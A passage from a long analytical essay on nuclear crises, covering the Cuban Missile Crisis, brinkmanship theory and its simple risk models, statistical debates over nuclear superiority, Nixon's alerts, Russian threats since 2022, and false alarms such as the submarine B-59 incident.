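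By the next morning the danger looked greater. Khrushchev now knew about the U-2, and the leadership met at a guesthouse outside Moscow. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), he opened by saying that Soviet forces had orders to retaliate if the Americans attacked, and that the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the missiles. Sergei describes an aide bringing news that Kennedy would speak on television at five o'clock. They took this to mean an invasion, so Khrushchev dictated his acceptance at once and had Radio Moscow broadcast it. In fact, American television was planning to repeat Kennedy's speech of the 22nd. If Sergei is right, Khrushchev hurried to end the crisis partly because of this mistake.

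### Kennedy's choices

Kennedy also wrote about the world rather than himself. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, he told Khrushchev he had assumed that no "sane man" would deliberately start a war that no country could win. Five days later, in the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), he warned that dragging out the dispute would bring "a grave risk to the peace of the world". Kennedy, like Khrushchev, was writing to an adversary, which weakens both men's words as evidence.

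Kennedy's decisions are more useful. He first leaned towards bombing the missile sites, but came to prefer a blockade, which would kill fewer people and give Khrushchev time to think. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the air strike, confirmed that even a large attack would destroy only 90 to 95 percent of the missiles. That would have left two to four of the 36 medium-range missiles that had reached Cuba, each with a one-megaton warhead available. By the reasoning of the previous section, a strike so unlikely to destroy every missile was not worth the risk.

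The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disagreed. On 19 October General Curtis LeMay of the air force told Kennedy that a blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" and that he saw no solution except immediate military action. On the recording of that meeting, Kennedy worries that an attack on Cuba would give Khrushchev an excuse to seize West Berlin, which the United States could not defend without nuclear weapons. Two aides recalled him saying after the meeting that if he did what the generals wanted, "none of us will be alive later to tell them they were wrong".

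That remark is the closest Kennedy comes to expressing fear for his own life, and it is not on the tape. It is also partly a joke, and "us" could mean the people in the White House or everybody.

But the generals would have been in just as much danger, as would most of Kennedy's civilian advisers, who worked in Washington, within range of the missiles in Cuba. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Four Miscalculations Almost Equaled One Nuclear War* (2001), a speaker who is evidently McNamara, the defence secretary, recalls that most of the president's military and civilian advisers recommended an attack. They believed that the Soviet Union would not respond militarily anywhere and that Cuba had no nuclear warheads. In Morgan's slightly different account, officials did assume that the long-range missiles had warheads, but overlooked the possibility of tactical ones.

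The Soviet Union had sent 164 warheads, 104 of them tactical. Officials in Washington learned about the tactical ones only in 1992. Advisers who faced roughly the same chance of dying gave opposite advice because they disagreed about how the Soviet Union would react. Personal exposure could not restrain an adviser who was confident that nothing would happen. It may also have mattered that only Kennedy would have had to give the order.

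Kennedy had said earlier that he would attack the battery responsible if Soviet forces shot down a U-2. When they did on 27 October, he held off, partly because Khrushchev had just offered a deal. Another U-2 had strayed over Siberia the same day, so both leaders had reason to wonder how much they controlled.

Most of Kennedy's advisory group also wanted to ignore the demand about Turkey, but Kennedy kept returning to it. The Jupiter missiles there were obsolete, and on the recordings he argues that any rational person would think the trade fair, and that a war would be hard to defend if people learned that he could have removed the missiles in Cuba by giving up those in Turkey. That evening he kept back his brother Robert and seven advisers, told them that he would offer to remove the Jupiters, and swore them to secrecy. Robert Kennedy took the promise to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin,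 on condition that nothing was put in writing. A few days later Robert refused a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the promise.

Kennedy was concerned here about the country and its allies, and also about how he would look. He was willing to give up the missiles to avoid a war, but he would not let voters or allied governments see him do it. Some of the advisers who knew about the bargain, including McNamara, denied it for years.

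The best-known figure for Kennedy's fear comes from his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, whose 1965 biography reported Kennedy's later remark that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed "somewhere between one out of three and even". The figure rests on one man's memory of a remark made after the danger had passed. Sorensen also admired Kennedy and later edited Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, which hid the bargain over missiles in Turkey. If the figure is accurate, Kennedy kept up the blockade and prepared to invade even though he thought the chance of war was at least one in three.

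### Military superiority, the bargain and politics at home

Soviet military weakness may explain why Khrushchev retreated and gave up more than Kennedy did, but it does not explain why Kennedy made any concessions despite having every military advantage. The United States had perhaps twenty times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. Nikolai Beloborodov, the Soviet general in charge of the warheads in Cuba, put the American advantage in conventional arms there at ten to one. Kennedy still did not feel safe, since a few surviving Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities. The conventional advantage also made nuclear war more likely in one respect, because Beloborodov saw tactical nuclear weapons as the only way to repel an invasion.

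Even if Khrushchev backed down because the United States was militarily stronger, fear is partly the explanation, since a weaker country backs down because it is afraid of what the stronger one will do. But Khrushchev may have feared losing Cuba and a local war, rather than dying in a nuclear one.

The bargain itself gave Khrushchev a reason to stop. He had sent the missiles partly to protect Cuba, and he came away with a promise that the United States would not invade. Whether the secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey moved him is less clear. In Sergei Khrushchev's account, an aide read out Dobrynin's report on the Turkish offer before his father decided. Malin's notes place the reading in a later session on the 28th, after Khrushchev had begun dictating his letter to Kennedy. If the notes have the order right, Khrushchev gave way before he knew the United States had agreed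 to remove the missiles from Turkey.

Domestic politics mostly discouraged both leaders from compromising. Republicans had been calling Kennedy timid over Cuba, and congressional elections were due in November. Khrushchev's farm reforms had failed, his missile programme was in trouble, and he needed a success. A leader who feared only for his position would have found it hard to make concessions in October 1962. Both men made them, which suggests that something outweighed this fear, most likely the danger of war.

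### Castro's message

Castro was in more danger than Kennedy or Khrushchev, and he urged Khrushchev to go further. In the early hours of 27 October, in a bunker beneath the Soviet embassy in Havana, he dictated a message to Moscow, published as *Fidel Castro's Letter* (1962). He expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours and thought an air strike more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never allow them to strike first with nuclear weapons. An invasion, he wrote, would be the moment to eliminate the danger forever, "however harsh and terrible the solution".

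The Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, asked Castro whether he meant that the Soviet Union should launch a nuclear strike first. According to Alekseev's report, quoted in *Dark Beyond Darkness* (Blight and Lang, 2018), Castro replied that he did not want to put it so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, "we should wipe them off the face of the earth". He put the chance of no attack at only five in a hundred.

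In his reply to Castro of 30 October, Khrushchev wrote that a first strike would have started a world war and that "Cuba would have burned in the fires of war" (Castro and Khrushchev, 1962, *Cuban Missile Crisis*). The Soviet Union and its allies would also have suffered greatly, he wrote. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he added, but to win with as few losses as possible. Khrushchev gave survival as his reason even though he had no need to convince Castro, a friend, of his peaceful intentions. But he also needed to justify a retreat that had infuriated Castro.

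Castro objected that Khrushchev had misread him. According to Alekseev (1962), in *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, Castro said he had meant a nuclear strike only if the Americans attacked Cuba and were killing Soviet troops there. Alekseev answered that Moscow had fully understood this condition. Castro was not proposing an unprovoked attack, but an invasion with conventional weapons would have met his condition, so he was still asking the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons first.

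Castro knew what this would mean for Cuba. In his letter to Khrushchev of 31 October, quoted in *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* on the blog dwkcommentaries, he wrote that "we would have been annihilated", but that Cuba had still not asked Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles or to yield. According to History News Network, McNamara asked Castro at a conference in Havana in 1992 whether he had known about the warheads, whether he would have recommended using them, and what would then have happened to Cuba. McNamara later said in the documentary *The Fog of War* that Castro answered that he had known, that he had recommended using them, and that Cuba would have been totally destroyed.

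Khrushchev thought the proposal was insane, according to Sergei. Blight and Lang, who organised the Havana conference, argue that it was rational given what Castro believed. Castro told the conference he had been certain that an invasion would lead to nuclear war and that Cuba would "disappear". The formula in the previous section partly supports them, because a leader who is certain of being attacked loses nothing by striking first. Fear of death restrains a leader only if restraint offers a chance to live, and Castro thought an invasion would remove that chance.

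This cannot be the whole explanation, because Castro was not relieved when the settlement gave him back the chance to live. He heard about it on the radio on 28 October, and in *Castro Addresses Conference* (1992) he describes the reaction in Cuba as profound indignation and says that a withdrawal had "never crossed our minds". He cared about sovereignty and honour, and resented becoming a bargaining chip. He also said that he would have accepted a withdrawal on honourable terms if Khrushchev had asked him, so he was not seeking death. In 2010 the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked him whether his advice still seemed logical, and he answered that "it wasn't worth it all". When The Miami Herald reported the exchange, Castro was already disputing how people had read it, and he insisted again that he had been writing only about an American invasion.

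Soviet officers controlled the missiles, so Castro could not launch them. If he had commanded them and the Americans had invaded, Kennedy's and Khrushchev's wish to live might not have prevented a nuclear war.

### Luck or control

Historians disagree about how close the crisis came to war. Martin Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020) and Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* (2021) both describe leaders who misunderstood each other and could not fully control their forces. Sherwin puts more emphasis on luck. Plokhy finds one mistake after another on both sides, but also credits Kennedy and Khrushchev with knowing that they could not win a nuclear war.

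Morgan also thinks the escape was narrow. Kennedy had told his commanders to be ready to bomb and invade on 29 or 30 October. Soviet troops had placed nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo, and a lieutenant with a few technicians could have fired them, because the warheads had no locks. The officers who shot down the U-2 acted without orders from Moscow. If the Americans had invaded, many more officers would have faced decisions like that under fire.

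Theodore Voorhees, a lawyer, argues instead in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* that much of the threatening language was posturing, that neither leader thought the dispute worth even a conventional battle, and that each could end it whenever he chose. He thinks this is why they settled so fast. The historian Sheldon Stern describes the book favourably in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, although he had earlier called 27 October the most perilous day in human history. Stern had also advised Voorhees and helped find a publisher, according to a note to readers.

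The Presidium notes give Voorhees some support. Khrushchev was discussing dismantlement three days after Kennedy's speech, and on October 27 he doubted that the Americans would attack. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, said in 1987 that Kennedy had also prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the Turkish trade publicly if the secret offer failed. If Rusk's memory was right, Kennedy might well have accepted the embarrassment of a public trade before ordering an invasion.

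Voorhees is less convincing about the leaders' control of the weapons. He admits that someone lower down could have fired by mistake or out of fear, but thinks the leaders' tight control made this less likely. The loss of the U-2 is strong evidence against that view. The three writers are partly answering different questions. Voorhees makes a good case about what Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted, but Sherwin and Plokhy are more convincing on how far the leaders' wishes decided the outcome.

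### The steps into the crisis and the agreements of 1963

Kennedy and Khrushchev had created the danger that they drew back from in October. Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs landing, and the CIA kept trying to overthrow Castro afterwards. Kennedy also let the Jupiter missiles in Turkey become operational in 1962, because removing them might have looked weak. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba although his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told him that they would cause a political explosion in the United States. Khrushchev believed that he could take the rivalry to the edge of war without starting one.

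A nuclear war could have killed Kennedy and Khrushchev in May 1962 just as it could have in October, unless their shelters saved them. That danger did not stop Khrushchev from deciding in May to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Morgan thinks Khrushchev was already acting from fear, but of losing Cuba, prestige and his standing among his colleagues. People often take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In September, Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive weapons in Cuba, and Khrushchev responded by sending more tactical nuclear warheads. The political scientist Robin Markwica, whose work Morgan reviews, finds that fear influenced four of Khrushchev's eight major decisions in the crisis. Fear evidently did not always make him more careful. He became cautious when war seemed days away, after the missiles were in place.

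Slow communication had frightened both governments during the crisis. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 in the afternoon, but the text did not start arriving in Washington until more than eight hours later. To make another such crisis easier to avoid, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link between their capitals. The "hotline", a teleprinter connection, opened that August, and neither side had to give up any weapons for it.

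Khrushchev had also written on 27 October that a settlement over Cuba could make it easier to ban nuclear tests. Negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both leaders had learned enough to want fewer confrontations and less radioactive fallout, and the treaty served both aims. But it allowed underground tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union used to continue developing new warheads. Within about ten years the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles.

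## Brinkmanship: raising a shared risk on purpose

Leaders of nuclear-armed states have threatened nuclear war over places such as Berlin and Cuba. These threats are hard to take literally, because a government that launches a nuclear attack on an opponent with second-strike capability invites its own destruction. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, calls such an attack "tantamount to suicide". An opponent who understands this ought to ignore the threat, but Kennedy and Khrushchev each took the other's moves seriously enough to make concessions.

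### The threat that leaves something to chance

Most strategists still start from Schelling's explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. Leaders cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but they can do something that might lead to one by accident, such as blockading an island, and keep doing it until the other side gives way. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and it is believable because nobody has to choose suicide. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising such a risk to make an opponent yield.

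Schelling later pictured two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can get their way by threatening to jump, because the jump would kill both. But if the ground is loose and the wind is strong, a climber who moves closer to the edge might slip and pull the other down, so the other may give in to get them both back to safety. On firm ground, with the edge clearly marked, moving closer would frighten nobody. Brinkmanship therefore needs a danger that the people creating it do not fully control.

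In a real crisis the danger can come from a faulty radar or from officers who act without orders, like those who shot down the U-2 over Cuba. Pauly and McDermott (2023) argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that it can also come from leaders losing their self-control. A leader who is calm when the crisis starts may be furious or humiliated a week later, and may then order something that had seemed unthinkable.

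Governments could also give up control on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and ordinary citizens to imagine a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia, and found that a nuclear threat could be more credible if an automated system would carry it out. But automating the threat also makes it more likely that everyone involved will be killed.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubted that crises slip into wars nobody chose. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* recounts how he examined the outbreak of the First World War, the standard example of such a war, and challenged the idea that statesmen had lost control of events. If wars start only when somebody decides to start them, the rivals in Schelling's account have little to fear from each other's brinkmanship. The record of October 1962 suggests that events were at least partly outside leaders' control,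 though no officer's unauthorised act started a war.

### One round of a crisis

A simple model shows how much risk a leader might accept. Suppose that yielding costs 10. Staying in brings an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10, unless a disaster happens first. The disaster has probability *r* and costs 1,000. Without a disaster the gains and losses average out to zero, so the expected value of staying in is

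(1 − *r*) × 0 − 1,000*r* = −1,000*r*.

This is better than yielding, which is worth −10, as long as *r* is below 1 percent. If the disaster is worth −10,000 instead, the limit falls to 0.1 percent.

So a worse catastrophe makes leaders more careful, but it never brings the risk they will accept down to zero. It also doesn't reduce the expected loss for leaders who take the most risk they will accept, because that maximum risk falls only in proportion to the increase in the loss. Such a leader accepts a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 or a 0.1 percent chance of losing 10,000, and the expected loss is 10 in both cases.

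The risk also accumulates. If a crisis lasts ten rounds and each carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, the total chance of disaster is about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99^10). A leader with these preferences would refuse that gamble if it came all at once, but could accept it one round at a time, because the risks of earlier rounds are already in the past.

The numbers are invented, but the model can also be applied to real estimates. Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at one in three or higher. In this model, a leader who accepts a one-in-three risk must think the disaster no more than about three times as bad as yielding. It is hard to believe that Kennedy saw nuclear war that way. Either the remark exaggerated the risk he had felt at the time, or he was not weighing the danger in anything like the way the model assumes.

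### Resolve and private information

The most risk a leader will accept depends on how likely the leader thinks the opponent is to back down. If the leader sees a 10 percent chance of that, the limit is 0.2 percent. It rises to 1 percent at even odds and to almost 1.8 percent when the leader is 90 percent sure. A leader who was certain to win would accept nearly 2 percent, and that maximum is roughly what the political scientist Robert Powell meant by resolve.

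If both sides knew each other's resolve, there would be little reason for a crisis, because the less resolute side would know it was going to lose and would yield at the start. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) models a crisis in which each state knows its own resolve but has to guess the other's. The states take turns choosing whether to quit or raise the risk. Each time one stays in, the other has more reason to think it is facing a determined opponent, but a timid state can also stay in, hoping to be mistaken for a determined one. The more resolute state does not always win, and the two can run a serious risk of disaster while they find out which is more resolute.

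Brinkmanship makes fear a bargaining weakness. A leader known to fear nuclear war more than the opponent does can expect the opponent to push harder, and so has good reason to hide the fear. Khrushchev's angry letter of 24 October, sent after he had ordered ships to turn back, fits this pattern. Hidden fear may still restrain the leader, but it cannot reassure the opponent, and the danger may increase if the opponent discovers it.

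In these early models the states' armies hardly matter, since each side can only raise or lower the chance of disaster. In a 2015 paper by Powell, the challenger chooses how much military force to use. More force improves its chance of winning the local dispute but also raises the risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more resolute side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) finds the same dilemma in actual crises and argues that conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent under certain conditions. One condition is that the threatened operation could succeed without crossing the threshold the challenger wants to stay below.

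### The stability-instability paradox

Mutual vulnerability may also make smaller conflicts more likely. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can attack the other in limited ways and expect no extreme response. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the nuclear level allows instability below it. Fear of catastrophe may therefore limit a war without preventing it.

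In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought twice along their disputed river border, although both countries had nuclear weapons and the Soviet arsenal was far larger. The Soviet Union put its missile forces in the Far East on alert for several days. That September Victor Louis, a writer with known KGB connections, warned in a London newspaper that Soviet weapons were aimed at Chinese nuclear facilities. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) cites research that found no evidence that Moscow ever seriously considered a nuclear strike. Moscow apparently wanted to frighten China into negotiating, and the two governments did begin talks.

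The paradox and Schelling's theory are in tension because brinkmanship works only if fighting might get out of hand, and that same risk makes limited fighting less safe. How far a leader dares to go therefore depends on a guess about a risk that nobody can measure.

Schram's model links the two ideas through the length of the war. The longer a war between nuclear powers lasts, the more chances there are for a mistake to turn it nuclear, and evenly matched armies take longer to reach a result. Schram assumes that the rate at which a war ends by conventional means is proportional to 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* now stands for the defender's chance of winning. When nuclear accidents are rare, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear accident is then roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 in an even contest and 0.09 when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, so the lopsided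 war has little more than a third of the even contest's nuclear risk.

Leaders who fear escalation may therefore attack harder, to finish quickly. Schram suggests this could explain why the Soviet Union used overwhelming force against the Hungarian revolution in 1956, when the West might have intervened. The Soviet government had other reasons to crush the revolution quickly, including the fear that it would spread. But the model still counts against the argument from self-interest, which depends on frightened leaders doing less.

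### Nixon's alert of October 1969

A leader can also try to gain an advantage by seeming not to care about the danger. Richard Nixon called this the madman theory. His aide H. R. Haldeman later recalled him saying, during the 1968 campaign, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". In the model's terms, Nixon wanted his opponents to think his limit on *r* was very high, or that he had none.

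President Nixon gave North Vietnam until 1 November 1969 to make concessions in the peace talks. In October he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a worldwide alert of American nuclear forces that lasted more than two weeks. Towards the end, nuclear-armed B-52 bombers flew patrols over Alaska. Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert and Soviet leaders to press North Vietnam to settle, but he kept it secret from the American public. Commanders carried out the orders without knowing their purpose.

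According to Perkovich, neither the Soviet nor the North Vietnamese government appeared affected. The deadline passed, Nixon did not carry out the escalation he had threatened, and American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973. A silent alert was a vague way to make a demand, and Soviet leaders had little reason to believe that Nixon would risk his country over a war he was already trying to leave. A more convincing performance might have been worse, because opponents who think a leader is mad have more reason to fear a surprise attack, and that fear can make attacking first look sensible, as in the first-strike calculation.

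In October 1973 the two men used an alert again, this time to warn the Soviet Union against sending troops to Egypt during the Arab-Israeli war. Kissinger said in 1985 that "we were far from a decision to go to nuclear war", and that the administration had never come close to one. Perkovich thinks this is roughly right, though Kissinger was often duplicitous. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to look as if they were near the edge while staying well back from it. This was a form of restraint, but they could judge only their own intentions, not how likely the alert was to cause a mistake by a bomber crew or a Soviet radar operator.

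Schelling described leaders as manipulating risk, meaning the probability of nuclear war and its consequences. Perkovich thinks they mainly manipulate people's horror at the thought of nuclear war, which may have little to do with its probability. If he is right, a threat can work even when the real danger is tiny, and people can overlook a real danger that nobody has made frightening.

### Whether nuclear weapons help states get their way

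According to the theory, the side able to bear more risk tends to win. Political scientists have tested this with statistics on past crises and reached opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. In the one-round model, a state that would lose 1,000 can accept twice as much risk as a state that would lose 2,000. Kroenig examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents from 20 crises, using a probit regression to estimate the probability that a state won. States with more nuclear weapons were significantly more likely to win, even after he accounted for conventional military strength and for which states get into crises.

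The result is fragile. In their Duck of Minerva reply, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann observe that the superior and inferior sides won about equally often in Kroenig's 20 crises. One crisis can also supply several of the 52 pairings, so the pairings are not separate tests. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, repeats the analysis with other reasonable ways of classifying the cases and building the model, and calls the original finding "extremely unrobust".

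Kroenig's cases are also a problem, because he took them from a general database of international crises, about 85 percent of which involve no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages from rebels in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither country had threatened the other or asked it for anything.

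Sechser and Fuhrmann based their own test on compellent threats, which demand that an opponent do something, such as withdraw from a territory, whereas deterrent threats demand that it refrain from acting. Their data cover 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Some threats had more than one challenger, so there are 242 challenger-target pairs, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The table gives the main results from *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book.

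| | Nuclear-armed challengers | Other challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Predicted success with other factors held equal | 29% | 41% |
| Predicted success against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Challengers that made a show of military force | 78% | 74% |
| Demands that concerned territory or leadership | 51% | 72% |

Only ten threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, threats succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. The gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is no longer statistically significant after controlling for other factors, so the data show no sign that nuclear weapons give challengers an advantage, but do not establish that they make threats less effective.

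Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by pointing out that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing a city intact or freeing hostages. Using them to punish a country for refusing a demand would turn much of the world against the attacker, and few demands are important enough to justify that. In 1968 North Korea held the crew of an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, for months despite American threats, and Iran held American embassy staff from 1979 to 1981. Neither country had a nuclear weapon, and neither would have lost much by releasing its prisoners.

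Kroenig replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that the test may be too weak to detect an effect. In the main results of their original article, conventional military strength and the importance of the dispute had no significant effect either, yet few people would conclude that military strength is useless in a confrontation. Another post on Duck of Minerva explains how success rates can mislead. If strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and both succeed half the time, their success rates are equal but the strong states get three times as much.

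Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, object that both camps have mostly counted demands made by countries that own nuclear weapons, rather than demands backed by a threat to use them. They find only ten compellent nuclear threats since 1945, of which three succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With so few cases, the usual statistical margin of error around the 30 percent success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so the rate is a poor guide to whether the next threat would succeed.

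They also explain why the size of an arsenal may not predict who wins. States that expect to lose tend to back down early, so the crises that become serious are mostly between states that are fairly well matched in strength and determination. The arsenal should matter more when the threat is a surprise, because the target could not have taken it into account earlier. Their example is Japan in 1945, which could not retaliate in kind.

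Bell and Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), suspect that nuclear crises work in several different ways and that results therefore depend on which cases a researcher includes. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further and rejects treating crises as interchangeable data points, because their outcomes depended on particular people and mistakes. That criticism applies to Sechser and Fuhrmann's data as well as Kroenig's.

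The evidence for an advantage from superiority is therefore weak. There is better evidence that nuclear threats rarely compel anyone, mainly because leaders have rarely made them. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that leaders often leave their arsenals out of a dispute even when this may mean political defeat. Shared danger probably explains some of this reluctance but not all of it, because nuclear-armed states have been just as reluctant to threaten countries that could not have hit back.

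### Russian nuclear threats since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine produced the longest run of nuclear signals since the Cold War. Announcing the invasion in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". France's foreign minister replied that NATO was a nuclear alliance too. In March, President Emmanuel Macron quietly sent two more missile submarines to sea to join the one usually on patrol. Voice of America, a US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion and mid-December 2024.

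Perkovich thinks only one of Russia's nuclear threats was serious. He asks, among other things, whether the person who can order a launch made the threat, whether it came with a clear demand, and whether the country's losses were bad enough to meet its own stated conditions for nuclear use. He also looks for physical preparations, which are more worrying if they are secret and rare. Most Russian statements were reminders that Russia has nuclear weapons, and Western governments saw no preparations to use them.

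The exception came in September and October 2022, when Ukrainian forces were driving the Russian army back. On 21 September Putin promised to use "all weapon systems available to us" to defend Russian territory, and added, "This is not a bluff." American intelligence agencies, which had intercepted Russian military communications, told President Joe Biden that the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons could be as high as 50 percent if its lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea was in doubt. On 27 October Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson two weeks later, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack.

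So the most serious threat of the war did not make Ukraine stop. But Russian troops left Kherson in good order and Crimea was never in immediate danger, so the conditions in the American estimate did not arise. Nobody knows whether Putin would have given the order if they had. Fear of the military response or of losing foreign support may have restrained him. That November, G20 leaders declared that even threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible", and Putin and other officials mentioned several times the condemnation that nuclear use would bring.

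Russia may have had more success in limiting what Ukraine's allies did. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* describes Russia as using implicit nuclear threats, along with force and propaganda, both to coerce Ukraine and to deter the West. NATO governments sent no combat troops in those years, and they supplied tanks and long-range missiles only after long hesitation. Some commentators complain that Russian bluffing deprived Ukraine of victory. Perkovich does not try to measure the effect, which would be hard because NATO governments had other reasons for caution, including limited weapons stocks and the wish to avoid even a conventional war with Russia.

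The one-round model may explain the difference. A leader will accept almost any risk of disaster when yielding would be nearly as bad as the disaster itself. Ukrainians believed that yielding would mean losing their country. For the United States or Germany, withholding a type of missile was a minor loss compared with a nuclear war, so even a small risk made them hesitate.

In June 2025 Ukraine's security services hid attack drones in cargo trucks and launched them at air bases deep inside Russia, destroying or damaging nuclear-capable bombers. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the raid as a sign that the threat of nuclear retaliation is losing its power to prevent conventional attacks. The threat did not stop Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from attacking part of the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and Russia responded with conventional missiles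 and drones.

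## Accidents and false alarms that leaders did not control

A crisis can also get out of control when nobody is practising brinkmanship, and a leader's fear of death offers little protection against an event that no leader chooses. If a war starts because of a submarine captain's decision or a computer fault, the leader may have to decide within minutes using bad information, or may never get to decide.

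### From sensor to launch order

By the 1970s American satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch 25 to 30 minutes before the warheads would land. Satellites and radars sent data to computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. The computers sent a count of incoming missiles to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers compared the count with the sensor readings and, if they were worried, held a series of increasingly urgent conference calls. The president would join only at the end and would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

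Near-misses, events that could have led to nuclear use if more had gone wrong, began at several points in this chain and outside it. On 27 October 1962, American fighters took off in Alaska to protect the U-2 that had strayed into Siberia. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* (Blanton) notes that the fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, but the spy plane got out before any shooting began. On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live displays. The pattern was unmistakably that of an all-out attack, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), and ten fighters took off before officers established that the sensors had detected no launches. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American submarine missile to Russian officers, who had never received Norway's advance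 notice. President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase in front of him before the alarm ended, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. However, Russia Matters reports that Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, thinks people have seriously exaggerated the danger.

### Submarine B-59

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. Kennedy said he was worried about harassing the submarines, and McNamara assured him that the navy would use only small signalling charges. Blanton relays a retired navy officer's account that sailors thought the charges had too little effect, so they packed grenades into toilet-paper tubes, which held the triggers shut until the grenades had sunk close to a submarine.

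Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-intercept team on the submarine B-59, described what happened on board in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. It was 45 to 50°C, men were fainting, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. After an especially loud explosion, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that the war might already have started and "We will die but we will sink them all." He then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and the political officer, and decided to surface instead.

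Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave a different account in an interview reported by the National Security Archive (2022). In his version, B-59 had already surfaced, and American aircraft were blinding Savitsky with searchlights and firing close to the submarine. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

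The evidence does not establish the popular story that Arkhipov cast a lone vote against nuclear war. Orlov describes a consultation in which two officers took part, and Ketov wasn't aboard. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov avoided the question of nuclear use. He said that a captain in Savitsky's place could have dived by instinct and believed himself at war, and that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Peace News notes that Orlov and two other officers from B-59 agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still underwater and then changed his mind, but still concludes that Arkhipov probably had an important part in that.

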